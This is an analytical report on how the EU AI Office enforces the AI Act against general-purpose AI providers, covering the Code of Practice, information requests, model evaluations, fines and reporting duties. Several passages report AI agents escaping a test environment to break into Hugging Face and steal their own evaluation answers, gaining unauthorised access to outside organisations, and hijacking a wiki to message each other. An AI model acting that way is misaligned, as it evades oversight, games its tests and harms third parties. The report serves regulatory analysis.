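The Commission has promised signatories a different focus of supervision, but it keeps all its powers over them, including the powers to demand documents, evaluate their models and fine them. Some companies may also wrongly treat a signature as immunity from these powers.

The copyright chapter helps a provider show that it has the required policy, with procedures such as a contact point and a way to handle complaints. It does not settle disputes with rightsholders over whether the provider was allowed to copy a particular book or photograph for training.

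Even a conscientious signatory may be unsure what it has promised. In October 2026 the EU's Publications Office released the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report devoted to Commitment 8 of the safety and security chapter, which concerns who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. Measure 8.1 requires the provider to allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Measure 8.2 requires it to give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, and Measure 8.3 requires it to promote a "healthy risk culture".

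The report interprets Commitment 8 using the methods lawyers use on legislation. It examines the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of each measure. It also draws on practice in other safety-critical industries. It concentrates on Measure 8.1, which it finds most in need of clarification, and provides a detailed checklist.

A company could therefore have signed in August 2025, assigned the four responsibilities in good faith and later found that its arrangement differs from the checklist. That would not prove that it had breached the Code, let alone the Act, but it would be wise to record why it chose its own arrangement. The Commission had considered the same text clear enough to declare adequate. That judgement can still hold, since a code can cover a duty and leave room for disagreement about the details, but signatories have less certainty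 than the Commission's promise of a "simple and transparent" route suggests.

### Is the Code voluntary only in name?

Critics can fairly object that a company is not free to refuse a code if refusing brings closer scrutiny. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes the Code as voluntary but also as the "default" means of demonstrating compliance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the safety and security chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. Given that status, even companies that reject the Code will find it hard to ignore.

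The extra requests for information are the weaker part of the objection. Every provider has to prove that it complies with the Act, and an authority that knows less about a company's methods needs to ask more questions. Without any code, all providers would face those questions. The extra requests would penalize a provider for not signing only if the AI Office kept making them after the provider had explained its compliance as fully as a signatory does.

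The gap analysis is more troubling because it measures even companies that rejected the Code against it. The Commission offers a gap analysis only as an example of how to explain alternative measures, but a provider that chose another format would be taking a risk. If the AI Office treated every departure from the Code as a shortcoming, it would in effect make the Code mandatory. A provider fined merely for departing from the Code would have a strong argument in court, because the Act allows other adequate means of compliance and the July 2026 amendment removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity.

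The pressure to sign also depends on a company's size. Meta can pay lawyers and engineers to design and defend a separate compliance system, but a small developer may find the Code's ready-made documentation form much cheaper than inventing an alternative, and so have less choice in practice. The Code is legally voluntary, and large companies can decline all of it, as Meta did, or part of it, as xAI did. How much freedom that gives them depends on whether the AI Office accepts safety or copyright measures that differ substantially from the Code's.

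## How the AI Office investigates and fines providers

Article 88 of the AI Act makes the European Commission the sole enforcer of Chapter V, so national authorities can ask it to act but cannot bring their own cases. The Commission can question a provider, test its model, order the provider to make changes or withdraw the model, and impose a fine. It can also fine a provider for obstructing an investigation, without proving that the model broke the rules.

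*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* sets out the procedure for evaluations and fines. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

Article 75, which the July 2026 amendment widened, also gives the AI Office powers over AI systems. These powers mainly apply when one company makes both the system and the model inside it. A company that sells a chatbot built on its own model could therefore face one kind of supervision for the chatbot and another for the model, but Regulation 2026/1755 covers only the model.

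### What can start a case

The AI Office can act on its own initiative, for instance after receiving an incident report. Article 89 also gives downstream providers the right to complain. For example, a company that builds a medical chatbot on someone else's model can complain that the model's provider breached Article 53 by refusing to explain the model's known limitations. The company must describe the facts and say which rules it thinks the provider broke. If the complaint leads to fining proceedings, the Commission must hear the company's views before closing the proceedings without a decision against the provider.

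高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that the Commission has opened an online channel for these complaints and a confidential tool for whistleblowers. A separate tool lets any person or company report suspected breaches that fall within the AI Office's exclusive powers.

A case can also start with the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. Under Article 90, the panel can issue a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. A simple majority of members must support the alert, and it must include reasons and the relevant facts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The Commission can then request information, evaluate the model or designate it as having systemic risk.

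On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of models, according to the European Commission. There is no sign that an alert followed.

### Why the Commission starts with dialogue

The AI Office prefers to begin with an informal technical compliance dialogue. It asks how the provider meets its duties, and the provider can ask what the AI Office expects. The European Commission argues that these talks have helped providers improve how they assess and mitigate systemic risks, and it planned to intensify them after August 2026.

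Starting with informal talks is reasonable because methods for testing advanced models are still developing and the provider knows far more about its model than the AI Office does. A provider may also speak more openly about a weakness if it does not expect a fine. But the Commission cannot fine a provider merely for being slow or vague in an informal conversation. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes a months-long wait for access to Mythos, an advanced Anthropic model, before the formal powers applied.

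### Requests for information

Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documentation a provider keeps under Articles 53 and 55, and any other information needed to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required and set a deadline.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in the EU. Two days later, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that the requests had gone to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The Commission confirmed the number on 1 September but did not name the companies, according to *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (AFP, 2026). AFP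 described the requests as a preliminary step before any formal investigation.

Not every provider received a letter. Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen explained that the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some developers, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). Not receiving a letter therefore does not mean that the AI Office is satisfied with a provider.

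Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright. Virkkunen gave more detail in a speech in Dublin on 14 October, listing "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used" among the topics (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the Commission separately pressed companies that had not published a summary of their training data.

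Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Few companies make such models, so most recipients probably got questions only about the duties that apply to every provider.

### Whether a "simple request" compels an answer

The letters were titled "Simple request for information", a term with a specific meaning in other EU laws. Under competition law and the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, the Commission cannot fine a company just for leaving a simple request unanswered. It must first adopt a decision requiring a reply. For example, it sent Microsoft an initial request about AI features in the Bing search engine in March 2024 and a legally binding one in May, according to the European Commission's *Commission compels Microsoft to provide information under the Digital Services Act* (2024).

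The AI Act makes no such distinction. Article 91 requires the provider to supply the information, and Article 101 allows a fine for a provider that "failed to comply with a request". Pisonero Hernández reported that Virkkunen had also said answering would become mandatory in August 2026. A recipient should therefore treat a letter based on Article 91 as compulsory, whatever its title.

A provider that ignored the letter might argue that the title misled it. This could help show that it had not acted intentionally, but the Commission can also fine providers for negligence, and a provider that did not check the legal basis of an official letter would have a weak defence.

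### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. According to The Next Web, the models were trying to steal the answers to their own evaluation. In the same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during security tests.

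Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both companies. According to Constantin's account of the report, the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests.

The Commission asked more questions in November, as Uuk (2026) noted in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor.

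As of early December 2026, there is no sign that the Commission has evaluated a model under Article 92, opened fining proceedings or fined a provider. Its investigations seem to have consisted of asking questions.

### Evaluating a model

If a provider's answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the Commission test the model itself after consulting the AI Board. It can also do so to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel.

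The Commission must adopt a decision specifying the access it wants and the deadline. Under Regulation 2026/1755, that access can include the source code, the model's weights (the numerical values it learned in training) and the infrastructure that hosts it. Evaluators can have the same access as the provider's employees, and more if necessary. The provider must not impose technical limits that seriously hinder the work, such as a query cap too low for a large test. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging so that it cannot see what the evaluators are testing.

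Article 92 probably allows the Commission to demand a model's weights. A provider might object that the article mentions source code but not weights, but it also allows "further appropriate technical means and tools". Some tests need the weights, such as those that check whether further training would remove a model's safeguards. A provider would have a stronger objection if the Commission could run the test through an ordinary programming interface, since the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation.

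The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It can choose them through an open call or a procurement procedure, or appoint members of the scientific panel directly. It must consider any contracts the experts have had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months, and any shared ownership, staff or resources. Many people with the right skills have worked with the large AI companies, so a complete ban on such links would have left few candidates. The provider can object to an expert in writing but cannot veto the appointment.

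### Ordering changes or a withdrawal

Article 93 lets the Commission request three kinds of measures:

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, such as completing the technical documentation
- measures to reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about it
- restricting the model's availability in the EU, withdrawing it or recalling it

The Act calls these "requests", but the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply. The Commission cannot order risk-reduction measures from documents alone, because those measures require an evaluation. The article does not require an evaluation for a withdrawal, but the withdrawal must still be necessary and appropriate.

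On 11 September 2026, Regnier publicly raised the possibility of withdrawals and recalls in extreme cases and told providers to "get their house in order" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

A provider of a model with systemic risk can avoid an order by offering commitments, which the Commission can make binding. If the provider breaks them, the Commission can reopen the case.

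In urgent cases the Commission can also order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens fining proceedings. It needs only evidence that at first sight points to an infringement (a prima facie finding) and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. This is the quickest way to block a dangerous model. Providers are likely to bring legal challenges against such orders, because they could lose access to the EU market before seeing the full case against them.

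### Preliminary findings and the provider's reply

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings. The provider has at least 21 days to reply. The Commission can extend this deadline if the provider gives good reasons before it expires, and can ignore a late reply.

The reply is limited to 50 pages, excluding annexes that contain only supporting evidence. Regulation 2026/1755 provides for written observations but not an oral hearing. Three weeks is a short time to answer a technical case about a large model, so a provider would be wise to organise its evidence while the Commission is still asking questions.

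The provider can see the Commission's file only after it receives the preliminary findings. It is then entitled to see every document cited in the findings, with business secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the other documents in the file unredacted, but cannot show them to the provider. Neither the provider nor these advisers can see the internal documents of the Commission, the AI Board or the scientific panel. These rules protect competitors and other companies that have supplied evidence, but a provider may have to rely on outside experts to judge material that its own engineers would understand better.

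### How long the Commission has

The Commission must impose a fine within five years of the breach. If the breach continues, the five years begin when it ends. The five-year period restarts if the Commission requests information or model access, invites the provider to a structured dialogue or opens proceedings, but the total cannot normally exceed ten years.

Suppose a provider's breach ends in October 2026. The Commission then has until October 2031 to impose a fine. If it sends a request in March 2029 for information about the breach, the deadline moves to March 2034. Another request in 2033 would extend the deadline again, but only to October 2036, ten years after the breach ended. Time spent in proceedings before the Court of Justice does not count towards the ten years.

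### How large a fine can be

The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit therefore applies to providers with a turnover above €500 million.

| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| €200 million | €6 million | €15 million |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million |

The smaller company's maximum fine is higher relative to its size, at 7.5% of turnover. Article 101 sets no lower maximum for small companies, though the fine must be proportionate and reflect the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement. Some news reports, including Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, mention fines of up to 7% of turnover. That maximum applies to other breaches of the Act, such as prohibited uses of AI.

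Withholding information, supplying incorrect or misleading information and refusing access to a model are separate grounds for a fine. The company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million for blocking an evaluation, even if its model complied with every other rule. Under the Digital Services Act, by contrast, the maximum is 1% of turnover for withholding information and 6% for breaking the main rules, so a company that has broken those rules might pay less if it withholds the evidence. The AI Act gives providers less incentive to do this.

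It is less clear whether the Commission can charge a provider for each day it refuses to cooperate. Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payments" in its rules for setting the amount, but expressly grants only the power to impose fines.

The provider can challenge a fine before the Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

### Do the powers reach models in testing?

The July incidents happened during testing, and Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Constantin reports that, for this reason, lawyers doubt whether the Commission can act. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around concepts such as placing on the market.

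The Commission told Soares that the duties of a provider of an advanced model run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". The Act partly supports this, since a provider may have to notify the Commission of a systemic-risk model before release. The Act also does not exclude testing in real-world conditions from its scope under Article 2(8). But a company whose model escapes from a closed test can argue that it never intended to test the model in the real world.

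The Commission has a better argument under its own Guidelines, which treat everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model. If a test version shares that run with a model already on sale in the EU, the Commission can argue that the model is on the market and the exclusion no longer applies. This argument would not work for a completely new model.

Even if the Commission is right about its powers, withdrawing a model achieves little when it is not yet on sale. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin also told Soares that a provider can say it has shut down the model and is using another. He suggested that regulators clarify which safeguards they can demand, such as limits on internet access until a problem is fixed. Such limits would do more to prevent another escape, but Article 93 would probably require the Commission to evaluate the model before demanding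 them.

### How Brussels learned of the Hugging Face incident

Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face incident from a company blog post, according to 高. But Commission officials told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed them before the incidents became public, Foo reported.

The officials' account is more convincing. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* also reported that OpenAI had notified the AI Office of the incident, and Herbosch (2026) agreed in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. But it is unclear how long before publication OpenAI notified the Office, which matters because Article 55 requires reporting without undue delay.

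More evidence supports Benifei's wider concern that the EU depends too heavily on what companies choose to disclose. In May 2026 OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers made this public in September, and the Commission confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had not filed an incident report. OpenAI said its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm claims that they had tried to exploit security flaws.

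News outlets disagree on whether OpenAI reported another case, in which its agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it to pass messages to one another. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported it. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cited the Commission as saying it had, although a spokesman would not say when. Both could be correct if OpenAI filed the report late.

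The Act is unclear about how severe an incident must be before a provider has to report it. Euractiv suggested that OpenAI may be reading the duty narrowly. Until the Commission or a court clarifies the threshold, the AI Office may continue to learn of some incidents from outsiders.

### Staff and the pace of enforcement

The Next Web reported that the AI Office's evaluation unit has 36 people. Before enforcement began, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reported that Pour Demain, a policy group that campaigns for stricter enforcement, found the planned staffing inadequate and recommended that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

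Outside experts can help with testing, but AI Office staff still have to choose what to test, judge the results and defend them in court. A team of 36 could probably evaluate a few models thoroughly, but it would struggle to check the claims of every provider that received a request in August.

Critics also want the Commission to move faster. Benifei told Soares that the AI Office has the powers it needs but not enough political backing, resources or technical expertise. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute called the August requests a necessary first step but not enough on their own. According to Uuk's newsletter, Pour Demain and other groups, joined by two MEPs and researchers including Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders in November to follow the requests with evaluations, market removals and fines. They also wanted the EU to be able to verify the computing use and test results that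 providers report.

The call for fines looks premature. The Commission sent its first requests only in late August, and a fine based on incomplete evidence could fail in court and weaken later cases. The case for an evaluation is stronger. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office reportedly found them insufficient, and it still had questions in November. If their formal answers also fall short, Article 92 allows the Commission to test the models itself, and another round of questions would be hard to justify.
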